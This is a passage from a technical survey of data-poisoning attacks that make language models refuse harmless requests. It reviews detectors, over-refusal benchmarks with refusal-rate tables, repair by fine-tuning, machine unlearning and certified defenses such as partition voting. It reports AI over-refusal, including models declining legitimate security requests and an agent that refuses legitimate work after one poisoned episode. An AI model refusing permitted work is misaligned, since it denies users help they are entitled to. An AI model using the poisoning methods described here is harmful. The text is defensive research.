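The test contained equal numbers of harmless and refused prompts, so guessing would be right half the time, and a detector with 5% accuracy would be wrong about almost every prompt. A more plausible reading of those low figures is that the detectors caught 5% to 13% of the poisoned prompts and raised few false alarms. This is consistent with the paper's F1 scores, which combine the share of poisoned prompts caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

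According to Al Mamun and colleagues, the detectors failed because they had no information about the topic the attacker had chosen. The training data may also have contributed. Half of the benign examples came from safety data, which teach a model to refuse harmful requests, so the detectors had to treat some refusals as normal. If poisoned and legitimate refusals use the same internal mechanism, their activations may look much the same. The detectors would then need to determine whether a request deserved a refusal, which is much harder than spotting an odd phrase.

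### Testing the finished model

Cinà and colleagues expect most indiscriminate attacks to fail when a customer checks the accuracy of an outsourced model on private test data. A developer who trains on outside data can run a similar test before release, but the test data need to come from a source the developer trusts. Developers often split one dataset into a training set and a test set. If the whole dataset is poisoned, both sets will contain the same share of refusals, and the model will get credit for refusing when its responses are compared with the reference answers in the test set.

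The test also has to measure the kind of damage the attack causes. Cinà and colleagues mention attacks that make a model less fair or increase its energy use and response time. An accuracy check can miss these attacks because they leave accuracy intact, and it can miss over-refusal for a similar reason.

Shu and colleagues tested a poisoned OPT model with 1.3 billion parameters on three general benchmarks. When poisoned refusals made up 10% of the training data, the model's accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, was 25.36%, compared with 25.39% for the clean model. Its results on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model can identify true statements, were also nearly unchanged. Developers usually score such tests by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the listed answers, so the model cannot refuse.

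The MMLU result is uninformative for another reason. The clean model scored near the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so it had no measurable knowledge to lose. On MT-Bench, where GPT-4 grades open-ended answers, the clean model scored 2.03 out of 10 and the poisoned one 2.14. Neither model was good enough for the test to show much damage.

A stronger model's score could fall further, but the drop could still be small. Suppose a model that normally scores 8.07 refuses a tenth of questions and scores 4.36 on those. Its average would fall by 0.37 points. MT-Bench has only 80 questions, and the average would vary by about that much from one set of 80 questions to another.

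Counting refusals is much more sensitive than averaging quality scores. If a clean model never refuses everyday questions and a poisoned one refuses 5% of them, a test of 100 such questions will produce at least one refusal more than 99% of the time. At a refusal rate of 1%, the chance falls to 63%, and a developer would need several hundred questions to be as sure of seeing one. Poisoning that causes refusals across all kinds of requests is therefore fairly easy to detect if someone tests for it.

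The same test can easily miss refusals limited to one topic, such as those Al Mamun and colleagues induced. A developer would need to test many topics and groups separately to find them.

### Over-refusal tests and their baselines

Specialized tests measure over-refusal on the kinds of prompts most likely to cause it. XSTest contains 250 handwritten prompts that look harmful but are safe. OR-Bench produces a larger variety of such prompts through automatic rewriting. However, unpoisoned models also refuse many of these prompts.

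Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *EVOREFUSE*, compared refusal rates for nine models on these and other tests. They also built their own test of 582 prompts by repeatedly rewriting instructions to make refusals more likely while checking that the instructions stayed harmless. None of the models was deliberately poisoned. The figures are percentages of prompts refused:

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench | New test |
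|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.2 | 0 | 4 | 12 |
| DeepSeek-7B | 5 | 14 | 24 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 5 | 7 | 25 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 27 | 38 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 9 | 27 |
| Gemini 1.5 | 8 | 6 | 24 |
| Gemma-7B | 11 | 15 | 26 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13 | 5 | 65 |
| Claude 3.5 | 19 | 18 | 74 |

A refusal rate of 15% on XSTest would be a large increase for Mistral and a decrease for Claude 3.5. The ranking of the models also depends on the test. Llama-3.1-8B refused more XSTest prompts than most of the others but was among the least likely to refuse on OR-Bench. It refused 65% of the prompts on the new test, partly because Wu and colleagues built the test by using this model to find prompts that caused refusals. Human reviewers rated about 7% of those prompts debatable or unsafe, so a few of the refusals may have been reasonable.

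Small differences in refusal rate are weak evidence on tests of this size. For a model that refuses 8% of 250 prompts, the standard error is about 1.7 percentage points. Wu and colleagues also give two figures for Llama-3.1-8B on XSTest, 13% in one table and 11% in another. They counted refusals in these tables by looking for stock opening phrases, which can miss some refusals.

Refusal rates also vary widely between subjects. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale et al., 2026) analyzed 2,390 legitimate requests from a competition in which students defend computer systems against professional attackers. Three unpoisoned models refused 12.2% of the requests overall. Claude 3.5 Sonnet refused 19.5%, GPT-4o 10.2% and Llama-3.3-70B 6.6%. These rates count vague, unhelpful guidance as a refusal, so they are not directly comparable with those from XSTest.

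The models refused 43.8% of requests for help making a system more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyze malicious software, but none of the requests to analyze logs. They also refused more often when users said they had permission (21.8% compared with 11.6%). Someone who saw only the requests about security could easily suspect that an attacker had poisoned the model on that topic. A developer used to such refusals might instead dismiss real poisoning as ordinary caution.

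Most of the models in these two studies date from 2024, and some newer ones refuse far less often. Anthropic reports on its website that Claude Fable 5.1 refuses 0.34% of harmless prompts, so a developer would expect about three refusals in 1,000. If the rate rose to 3%, the developer would expect about 30.

To find out whether particular data increased refusals, a developer can train one model with the data and one without, then compare how often they refuse the same trusted prompts. A similar defense worked for SpamBayes by testing emails one at a time. A single refusal among tens of thousands of training examples would have too little effect to measure, so the comparison makes more sense for a whole source of data, though each source requires an extra training run.

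### Repair by further training

Once a developer knows that a model refuses too much, the least expensive response may be to continue training it on good data. Al Mamun and colleagues tested this on poisoned Llama-2-7B models that refused about 90% of requests about a target group, fine-tuning them on 1,000 instructions about cricket. After 150 epochs, the models still refused 27% of requests about men, 26% about the Democratic Party, 20% from lawyers and 19% from gamers.

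So the additional training removed most of the refusals but left a substantial share. Similarly, the medical chatbot described earlier still had a 23% refusal rate for South Asian patients after developers' usual fine-tuning on 10,000 pairs of medical questions and answers.

However, neither experiment was a serious attempt at repair. The cricket data contained nothing designed to teach the model to answer questions about lawyers or political parties. The experiment shows what happens when an unsuspecting user adapts a poisoned model to another purpose. A developer who noticed the refusals could train it on good answers to the refused requests, which might work much better.

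Research on ordinary over-refusal supports this expectation. Wu and colleagues found that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B only on safety data increased its refusals on XSTest from 11% to 47%. When they added 3,000 harmless prompts that resembled harmful ones, paired with helpful answers, the rate was 6%. A version trained with DPO, with helpful answers as preferred and refusals as rejected, refused 2%.

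Safety declined modestly. On HarmBench, a set of harmful requests, the original model refused 94%, the model trained only on safety data 100%, the version with added look-alikes 96%, and the DPO version 89%. The experiment is only indirect evidence about repair because Wu and colleagues added the good examples during safety training, not after a model had already learned to refuse too much. It also involved no deliberate poisoning.

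### Unlearning the poison

Machine unlearning tries to remove the influence of particular training examples without retraining the whole model. Ideally, the result would match a model trained from the start without those examples, so unlearning poisoned examples would also remove the behavior they taught. Much of the interest in unlearning comes from privacy law, because people may have the right to ask for their data to be deleted.

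*Machine Unlearning of Features and Labels* (2021) tested unlearning as a way to repair an image classifier after an attacker swapped some of its training labels. The classifier reached 87% accuracy without poisoning and did worse with it. The fastest unlearning methods reduced the damage in about 10 seconds, compared with more than 15 minutes for retraining, but no unlearning method removed it completely.

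In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested several practical unlearning methods for large neural networks. The methods had worked well in other settings but failed to remove the effects of several kinds of poisoning, including indiscriminate attacks. In the version published in 2025, they conclude that unlearning shows some promise as a less computationally demanding way to remove poison, but is not yet ready for practical use and offers little advantage over retraining.

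*Position* (2026), a paper about how researchers use the term "unlearning", explains why poisoning is a demanding test for unlearning methods. A method can stop a model from reproducing specific text without removing the general behavior that the text taught. For induced refusal, the equivalent would be a model that no longer repeats the poisoned refusals but still refuses new harmless requests.

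*MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning on a ResNet-18 image classifier with either flipped labels or a backdoor, and found that its effectiveness varied greatly with the type of poisoning and the setup. One method preserved the model's accuracy when unlearning 2,500 flipped labels but not 5,000. These tests assumed that the developer had already identified the poisoned examples, which is often the hardest part.

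Goel, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, gave each unlearning method only a random fraction of the poisoned examples and measured whether the model recovered. One attack added a small white pattern to images and gave them all the same wrong label. The other swapped the labels on half the images in two classes, such as cats and dogs, without adding a pattern.

Even complete retraining failed when the developer had identified 80% of the poison, because the model learned the unwanted behavior again from the remaining 20%. This happened although poison made up only 1% of the training data. A method called Selective Synaptic Dampening removed the backdoor when Goel and colleagues gave it only 10% of the poisoned images, but it also significantly reduced overall accuracy. It failed completely on the swapped labels.

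Partial removal may work better against refusals spread over all kinds of requests, because clean answers to similar requests counteract the refusals that remain. If a developer removed 80% of the refusals from a dataset with 10% poison, the poison rate would fall to about 2.2%. Goel and colleagues did not test this kind of attack, but they note that it is hard to define which inputs unlearning should repair when poisoning affects all of them.

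Some methods try to find more of the poisoned data by starting from the harm it caused. *Delta-Influence* (2024) uses a model's abnormal behavior on as few as one test example to trace the training data responsible, then retrains the model without those data. A similar search in a language model could start from an unnecessary refusal. Identifying the source of the poisoned data may be easier than identifying each poisoned example. Cinà and colleagues recommend recording who supplied or changed which data, so that a developer can exclude a malicious contributor after an attack.

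With such a record, retraining is a realistic option for poisoned instruction data. The developer can drop everything from the suspicious source and repeat instruction tuning from the pretrained model. If the poison entered during pretraining, retraining would mean repeating the most expensive stage of development, so unlearning would be much more valuable if it worked.

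## Certified defenses, from classifier votes to generated text

Developers can only test filters and detectors against attacks they know about. A certified defense has a proof that covers every attack within a stated budget, including attacks nobody has invented yet. Researchers have proved two kinds of guarantee for classifiers. One limits how high the average loss can rise. The other covers a single prediction and gives its certified radius, the number of training examples an attacker could change without changing that prediction. In 2026 researchers extended the second kind to generated text, but no published certificate appears to cover induced refusal.

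### A limit on the overall damage

Steinhardt, Koh and Liang (2017), in *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks*, studied a developer who discards outliers and trains on the rest. The proof resembles the one behind Suya and colleagues' later bound, but it compares the trained model's total loss with that of every possible model $\theta$, not just the clean classifier. Whatever poison the attacker chooses, the trained model's average loss on clean data is at most about

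$$\min_\theta \left[\frac{1}{n} L(\theta;\, D_{tr}) + \varepsilon \max_{(x,y)\in F} \ell(\theta;\, x, y)\right],$$

where $D_{tr}$ holds the $n$ clean examples, $\varepsilon$ is the ratio of poisoned to clean examples, and $F$ is the set of examples that the filter accepts.

The search for the best $\theta$ alternates between finding the accepted example with the highest loss under the current model and adjusting the model to reduce the loss on that example and on the clean data. The examples it finds also form a working attack, so the developer gets both an upper limit on the damage and an attack to compare with it.

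The results for SVMs depended heavily on the dataset. Steinhardt and colleagues first used an idealized filter that knew the true center of each class. With poison equal to 30% of the clean data, none of their attacks raised the error above 4% on MNIST digits (1 or 7) or the Dogfish photographs, where the certified limits were 7% and 10%, respectively. On film reviews, 3% poison raised the error from 12% to 23% with the same type of filter. The reviews had 89,527 word features, many of them irrelevant, which gave the attacker many ways to make poison that passed the filter.

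When the filter had to estimate the centers from the poisoned data, the two image datasets were still safe with up to 5% poison. But at 30% poison, the best attack raised the error from 1% to 40% on the digits and from 1% to 22% on Dogfish.

The proof also requires a convex loss, which has no poor local minima where training can get stuck. Neural networks do not meet this condition. Computing the bound also requires clean data, so Steinhardt and colleagues recommend using it to compare defenses at the design stage, not as a guarantee for a deployed system.

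The underlying argument still gives a rough idea of what to expect from poisoned refusals. Suppose that a share $p$ of the training examples refuse harmless requests, the rest answer them, and training finds the lowest possible loss. One candidate is a model that refuses every request with probability $p$, and the trained model's total loss cannot be higher than that. If we count only the loss for the choice between refusing and answering, the share of clean training requests that the model would be more likely to refuse than answer is at most

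$$\frac{-p\log p - (1-p)\log(1-p)}{(1-p)\log 2}.$$

The limit is about 8% at a poison rate of 1% and 52% at a rate of 10%. It applies only to requests in the training data, so a model could refuse new ones more often. Still, it suggests that a small share of refusals in that data should not make a well-trained model refuse most of what it learned to answer from clean data.

### One prediction at a time

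A limit on the average loss gives no assurance about any particular answer. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, certified individual predictions with a simple voting scheme:

1. The developer divides the training set into shards, using a fixed calculation on each example's own content. For images, Levine and Feizi added up the pixel values, divided by the number of shards and used the remainder. Adding or removing one example therefore never moves another to a different shard.
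2. The developer trains a separate model on each shard, with a fixed order and random seed, so that the same shard always produces the same model.
3. All the models vote on each new input, and the class with the most votes wins.

An attacker who adds or removes one example changes only one shard, and so at most one vote. The proof makes the pessimistic assumption that a single poisoned example gives the attacker full control of that vote. Moving a vote from the leading class to the runner-up narrows the gap between them by 2. If the leader has $V_1$ votes and the runner-up $V_2$, no $k$ changes can alter the prediction when

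$$V_1 - V_2 \ge 2k + 1.$$

Suppose 20 models vote on how to begin the reply to a harmless request. Fourteen vote to answer, 4 to refuse and 2 for something else. The gap is 10, so the condition holds for $k = 4$. If four hostile changes each switch a vote from answering to refusing, answering still leads by 10 votes to 8. A fifth would produce a 9–9 tie, which the tie-breaking rule would decide.

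Editing an existing example counts as one removal and one addition, so it can affect two shards. If the developer assigns examples to shards by instruction alone, an attacker who changes only the response affects just one shard.

The certified radius can never exceed half the number of shards. More shards raise that ceiling but leave less data for each model, as Levine and Feizi's results show:

| Dataset | Shards | Average accuracy of one model (%) | Accuracy of the vote (%) | Median certified radius |
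|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (60,000 images) | 1,200 | 77.0 | 95.9 | 448 |
| MNIST | 3,000 | 49.5 | 93.4 | 509 |
| CIFAR-10 (50,000 images) | 50 | 56.4 | 70.2 | 9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 250 | 35.2 | 55.7 | 5 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 23.2 | 44.5 | None |

The median radius is the attack size at which the vote is correct and certified for half of the test images. With 1,000 shards, the vote on CIFAR-10 was correct for fewer than half of the test images, so there is no median radius.

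Nine images are 0.018% of the CIFAR-10 training set. Engstrom and colleagues lowered accuracy by 14 points by replacing 2.5% of their training set. The certificate provides no guarantee against attacks between those sizes, and obtaining it greatly reduces accuracy on clean data.

Certificates are much stronger when the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn features from all the unlabeled images, and the developer divides only the labels among the shards. With 1,000 shards on CIFAR-10, this defense was 89.0% accurate and had a median certified radius of 392 label flips, or 0.8% of the labels. Fine-tuning a language model is similar, because the model for each shard can start from the same pretrained model and needs relatively few examples. But poison in the pretraining data would affect every model in the vote.

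### Other routes to a certificate

Earlier in 2020, Rosenfeld and colleagues had used randomized smoothing to certify linear classifiers against label flips. Their method is equivalent to training many classifiers, each on labels flipped at random with a fixed probability, and taking the most common prediction. If the prediction survives heavy random flipping, a small number of flips chosen by an attacker cannot change it. For linear classifiers, they could calculate the result without training the many classifiers. Levine and Feizi report that this method's median certified radius on CIFAR-10 is 175 flips, less than half that of their own method.

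Smoothing can also certify a classifier against small changes to its training images. Hong, Carlini and Kurakin (2024), in *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning*, added noise to the training images, removed it with an image-generating model, and trained a classifier on the result. They trained 10,000 classifiers to obtain their certificates. The guarantee applies only up to a limit on the total change in pixel values, and that limit has no obvious equivalent when an attacker replaces a whole answer with a refusal.

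Bagging trains each model on a random sample of the data, so a poisoned example affects only the models whose samples include it. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A Framework of Randomized Selection Based Certified Defenses Against Data Poisoning Attacks*, calculated how far ahead the winning class must be. If the attacker alters $\rho$ of $n$ examples and each model draws $n_s$ examples with replacement, the winner's share of the votes must exceed the runner-up's by at least

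$$2 - 2\left(1 - \frac{\rho}{n}\right)^{n_s}.$$

With 50,000 examples, samples of 1,000 and ten altered examples, the required lead is 36 percentage points. With 35 altered examples, it exceeds 100 points, so no prediction can be certified. Chen and colleagues also let every model train on all the data known to be clean and sampled only the rest, which would suit a developer who trusts some contributors.

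Bagging certificates have a small chance of being wrong because the developer estimates the vote shares from a limited number of models. They have also been weaker in practice than certificates from partition voting. Wang, Levine and Feizi (2022) report in *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* that with ten poisoned examples, bagging certified correct predictions for less than 40% of CIFAR-10 test images, and partition voting for more than 46%.

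Their own method, finite aggregation, cuts the data into smaller pieces and gives each piece to $d$ models in a fixed pattern. It trains $d$ times as many models, so each poisoned example reaches the same share of them as before. But some of the models it reaches may already vote against the leading class, and the attacker gains less by controlling those. Finite aggregation raised the certified share of CIFAR-10 images by up to 3.9 points without lowering accuracy on clean data.

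Run-off election, which Rezaei and colleagues introduced in 2023, adds a second round in which every model chooses between the two leading options. Models that first voted for a minor option then also count toward the final gap between those two. The method can reuse the models from partition voting, but it needs each model's scores for the options, not just its top choice.

Differential privacy limits the influence of each example by adding random noise during training. In its strictest form, changing one example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most $e^\lambda$, and changing $k$ examples by at most $e^{\lambda k}$. Ma, Zhu and Hsu used this property to certify models against poisoning in 2019. If a model has a 1% chance of refusing a request and $\lambda$ is 0.1, changing 20 examples can raise that chance to at most 7.4%. With 50, the limit exceeds 100%, so it guarantees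 nothing. A smaller $\lambda$ gives more protection but requires more noise, which usually lowers accuracy. The method is attractive partly because a refusal in any wording can count as a single outcome.

All these methods change how the developer trains the model or makes predictions. In *Certified Robustness to Data Poisoning in Gradient-Based Training*, Sosnin, Müller and colleagues (2024) analyzed ordinary training instead. They tracked a lower and upper limit for every parameter and widened these limits at each step to allow for the worst possible poison. A prediction is safe if every model within the final limits would make it. The analysis usually took less than twice as long as normal training.

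But the limits widen quickly, so useful guarantees require large batches and short training. The budget also applies to each batch, not to the whole dataset. On MNIST, the method never certified more than partition voting did, though partition voting used 3,000 models. The method did give a meaningful guarantee about availability when Sosnin and colleagues fine-tuned the last layer of a classifier for retinal scans. The guaranteed accuracy stayed above the original model's accuracy until about 600 labels in each batch of 6,000 could be wrong.

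In *Exact Certification of Data-Poisoning Attacks Using Mixed-Integer Programming*, Sosnin, Knapp and colleagues (2026) made the certificate exact by expressing all of training as one optimization problem. A solver can then find the worst attack and prove that no other is worse. They tested this only on models with a single linear layer. With 100 training examples and a one-hour limit, the solver could prove its answer optimal for at most five label flips.

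Other recent work still certifies a choice among fixed classes. In *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025) classified images by comparing them with a few labeled examples and with the text of each label, discarding the most extreme distances. On one image benchmark, 92% of predictions were correct and certified against three poisoned examples. The system uses language to describe the classes but does not generate text.

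### From votes to sentences

*Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (Ghitu and Wicker, 2026) explains why partition voting does not transfer directly to generated text. A developer could calculate a certified radius for each token separately, but the radius for the tenth token assumes that the first nine stay the same. If an attacker changes the third token, the models predict the tenth from different text, and its radius no longer applies. Treating each complete response as a class doesn't work well either. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^{100}$ possible responses of 100 tokens, and the models would rarely vote for the same one.

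The models therefore vote on every token. The winning token is added to the text, and all the models continue from there. The certified radius for a passage is the smallest radius of any token in it. An attacker within that radius cannot change the first token, so the second vote starts from the same text. The attacker cannot change that result either, and the same holds for every later token in the passage.

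This procedure certifies stability, meaning that no token changes. Stability is often stricter than necessary, because a response can change its wording without becoming harmful. Ghitu and Wicker therefore also define validity, meaning that an attacker cannot make the model produce a specified harmful token or passage.

Stability and validity certificates can differ a lot. Suppose 20 models choose the first word of a reply, with 8 votes for "Sure", 7 for "Here" and 5 for "The". One changed vote can make "Here" win, so the stability certificate covers no changes. For "Sorry" to win outright, the attacker would need to take six votes, leaving the other words with 5, 5 and 4. Taking five would leave all four words tied. Targeted Partition Aggregation (TPA), Ghitu and Wicker's algorithm for validity, uses the same strategy, taking votes from the leading option until it ties with the next, then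 from both, and so on until the target wins.

### Tool calls and preference data

The largest test involved an agent choosing among 150 software tools. Ghitu and Wicker divided 50,000 training examples into 500 shards of 100 and fine-tuned a separate adapter for OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, a small open model, on each shard. They measured how many changes an attacker would need to replace the agent's tool call with a different valid one.

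The median radius was 249, or 0.5% of the training data. The maximum is 250, so in a typical case nearly all the models agreed. Some of that agreement may come from their shared starting point, since each adapter was trained on only 100 examples.

The ensemble chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. Ghitu and Wicker do not compare it with one model trained on all 50,000 examples, so it is unclear how much splitting the data reduces accuracy. Certified tool calls can also be wrong, because the guarantee covers only whether poison could change them.

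Each response took 150 seconds on one GPU, up from 0.3 seconds for the original model. Running the models in parallel could restore the original speed but would require much more hardware. Adapting only the last three layers made responses about six times faster, but accuracy fell to 54% and the median radius to 163.

For preference training, they divided Anthropic's HH-RLHF dataset into only 20 shards and trained three models on each with DPO. The table gives the percentage of prompts for which the first token was certified not to change:

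| Model | Plain vote, k = 1 | Plain vote, k = 5 | Plain vote, k = 9 | Run-off, k = 1 | Run-off, k = 5 | Run-off, k = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | 94.6 | 70.2 | 45.5 | 100 | 96.3 | 62.0 |
| Gemma2-2B | 86.3 | 45.2 | 9.6 | 100 | 90.6 | 42.4 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 91.8 | 67.4 | 22.5 | 100 | 94.8 | 53.9 |

The guarantees covered only short passages. Even with run-off voting, the average certified passage was about eight tokens long at $k = 1$, three to five at $k = 5$, and around one at $k = 9$.

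The validity tests used the unsafe responses in HH-RLHF as the text to prevent. At $k = 5$, TPA certified for 96% to 99% of prompts that the attacker could not force the first unsafe token. At $k = 9$, the share of prompts certified fell to between 26% and 55%.

Ghitu and Wicker also calculated a collective certificate for groups of 100 prompts. The attacker has to choose one set of poisoned examples for the whole group, so the best choice for one prompt may be a poor choice for another. This assumption is realistic for availability poisoning, where the attacker wants the same poison to affect as many requests as possible.

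The collective figures for validity are high, at 93% to 99% of prompts when $k = 9$. The collective approach raised the results for stability by less than ten points. Under the paper's printed formula, the attacker can exploit only models that already vote for the harmful token, but the accompanying proof describes the opposite. The individual certificates are safer to rely on until someone resolves this inconsistency.

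Ghitu and Wicker conclude from their certificates that supervised fine-tuning is much more secure than DPO. Their evidence is weak if it comes from the main experiments, because these compare 500 models choosing tools with 20 models writing open-ended replies. In PoisonBench, the brand-insertion attack worked much better in supervised fine-tuning than in preference training, which suggests the opposite.

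### A real attack beyond the certificate

Certificates are calculated for the worst-case attack, so an ensemble may resist real attacks far outside its certified radius. Ghitu and Wicker tested PoisonBench's triggered attack, which inserts brands and political topics. They poisoned about 10% of the preference data, enough to reach all 20 shards, so the certificate provided no guarantee.

The ensemble still resisted the attack. The attack's success rate ranged from 1.3% to 48.9% on a single model, depending on the model and topic, but never exceeded 5.7% on the ensemble. The rate was lower on the ensemble in all 24 comparisons.

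Voting may not fully explain the result. The single model trained for 5,000 steps on the full dataset, while each ensemble member trained for 250 steps on a twentieth of it. A model that sees a twentieth of the poisoned examples may not learn the backdoor. Testing one ensemble member alone would help separate the two effects.

This matters for refusal because splitting the data reduces the number of poisoned examples each model trains on, but not their proportion. If poisoned refusals make up 1% of the whole dataset, they make up about 1% of each shard. Even without a vote, splitting should therefore weaken triggered attacks more than attacks that cause refusals without a trigger.

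Voting could still help if different models refuse different requests. If each of 20 models independently refused a given request 10% of the time, ten or more would refuse it in fewer than one in 100,000 votes. But models that start from the same weights and learn from similar data tend to make the same mistakes. If the poison makes most of them refuse the same request, the majority vote will be a refusal, even if a few models would have answered.

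### Certified radii against refusal budgets

Published refusal attacks mostly use more poison than these ensembles can certify against. A guarantee against $k$ changes requires at least $2k + 1$ shards, even if every model votes the same way. The table shows what this would mean for the attacks described earlier, assuming that a poisoned response stays in the same shard as the answer it replaces:

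| Attack | Poisoned examples | Training examples | Minimum number of shards | Examples per shard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow topic (Al Mamun and colleagues) | About 20 | 10,000 | 41 | 244 |
| Broad topic (Al Mamun and colleagues) | 200 | 10,000 | 401 | 25 |
| General refusal, 1% poison (Shu and colleagues) | 520 | 52,000 | 1,041 | 50 |
| General refusal, 10% poison (Shu and colleagues) | 5,200 | 52,000 | 10,401 | 5 |

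The tool-calling ensemble's median radius of 249 is less than half of 520, the smallest number of poisoned refusals in the OPT study. The preference ensembles could tolerate nine changes at most. Certificates are more realistic against attacks on a narrow topic, which need few examples. But a model trained on 244 examples might see hardly any about that topic, so the votes might not be close to unanimous.

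A developer could instead assign examples to shards by contributor. One person could then change only one vote, however many refusals they submitted, and the certified radius would be measured in hostile contributors. This would work only if attackers could not easily create many accounts.

Partition voting is even less practical for pretraining. A guarantee against 250 poisoned documents would require at least 501 separately pretrained models. Training them on equal shares of the data might take no more computation than training one model on all of it, but each would learn from about 0.2% of the text.

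### Refusals as votes

A refusal can be worded in many ways, so a certificate that rules out "Sorry" as the first token does not rule out "Unfortunately". Votes on single tokens can also be misleading. If 8 of 20 models begin with "Sure", 6 with "Sorry" and 6 with "Unfortunately", "Sure" wins even though 12 of the 20 models began a refusal.

One solution would be to let each model write a full reply, have a trusted classifier label it as an answer or a refusal, and take the vote over those labels. Levine and Feizi's original guarantee would then apply to the decision to answer. In the earlier example with 14 votes for an answer, 4 for a refusal and 2 for something else, the last two might be refusals worded differently, which would make the gap 8 and the certified radius 3. The guarantee would not cover the answer's content, and its practical value would depend on the classifier recognizing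 indirect and partial refusals.

Ghitu and Wicker's validity tests guarded against unsafe answers, so a refusal counted as a success. The same algorithm could treat refusals of harmless requests as the text to prevent, but Ghitu and Wicker did not test this.

Their results suggest that refusals can make a certificate look better. In votes on five-token phrases, later phrases were often more robust than the researchers had expected, because the models tended to fall back on a standard refusal and so agreed on the wording. The effect grew with the number of shards, as each model had less data. Splitting the data might therefore increase over-refusal even without an attacker, and a vote could certify an unnecessary refusal as perfectly stable. Measuring refusals of harmless requests alongside the certified radius would show whether this happens.

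Certificates for training data also don't cover changes that a system makes to itself after training. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) tested an agent that revises its own security policy as it gains experience. The agent completed all 50 legitimate requests about memberships and invitations before the attack, but 18 after one poisoned episode, and it then refused at least one legitimate request in each of ten runs. It still blocked every attempt to hijack it with hidden instructions, so a test of security alone would have missed the damage.
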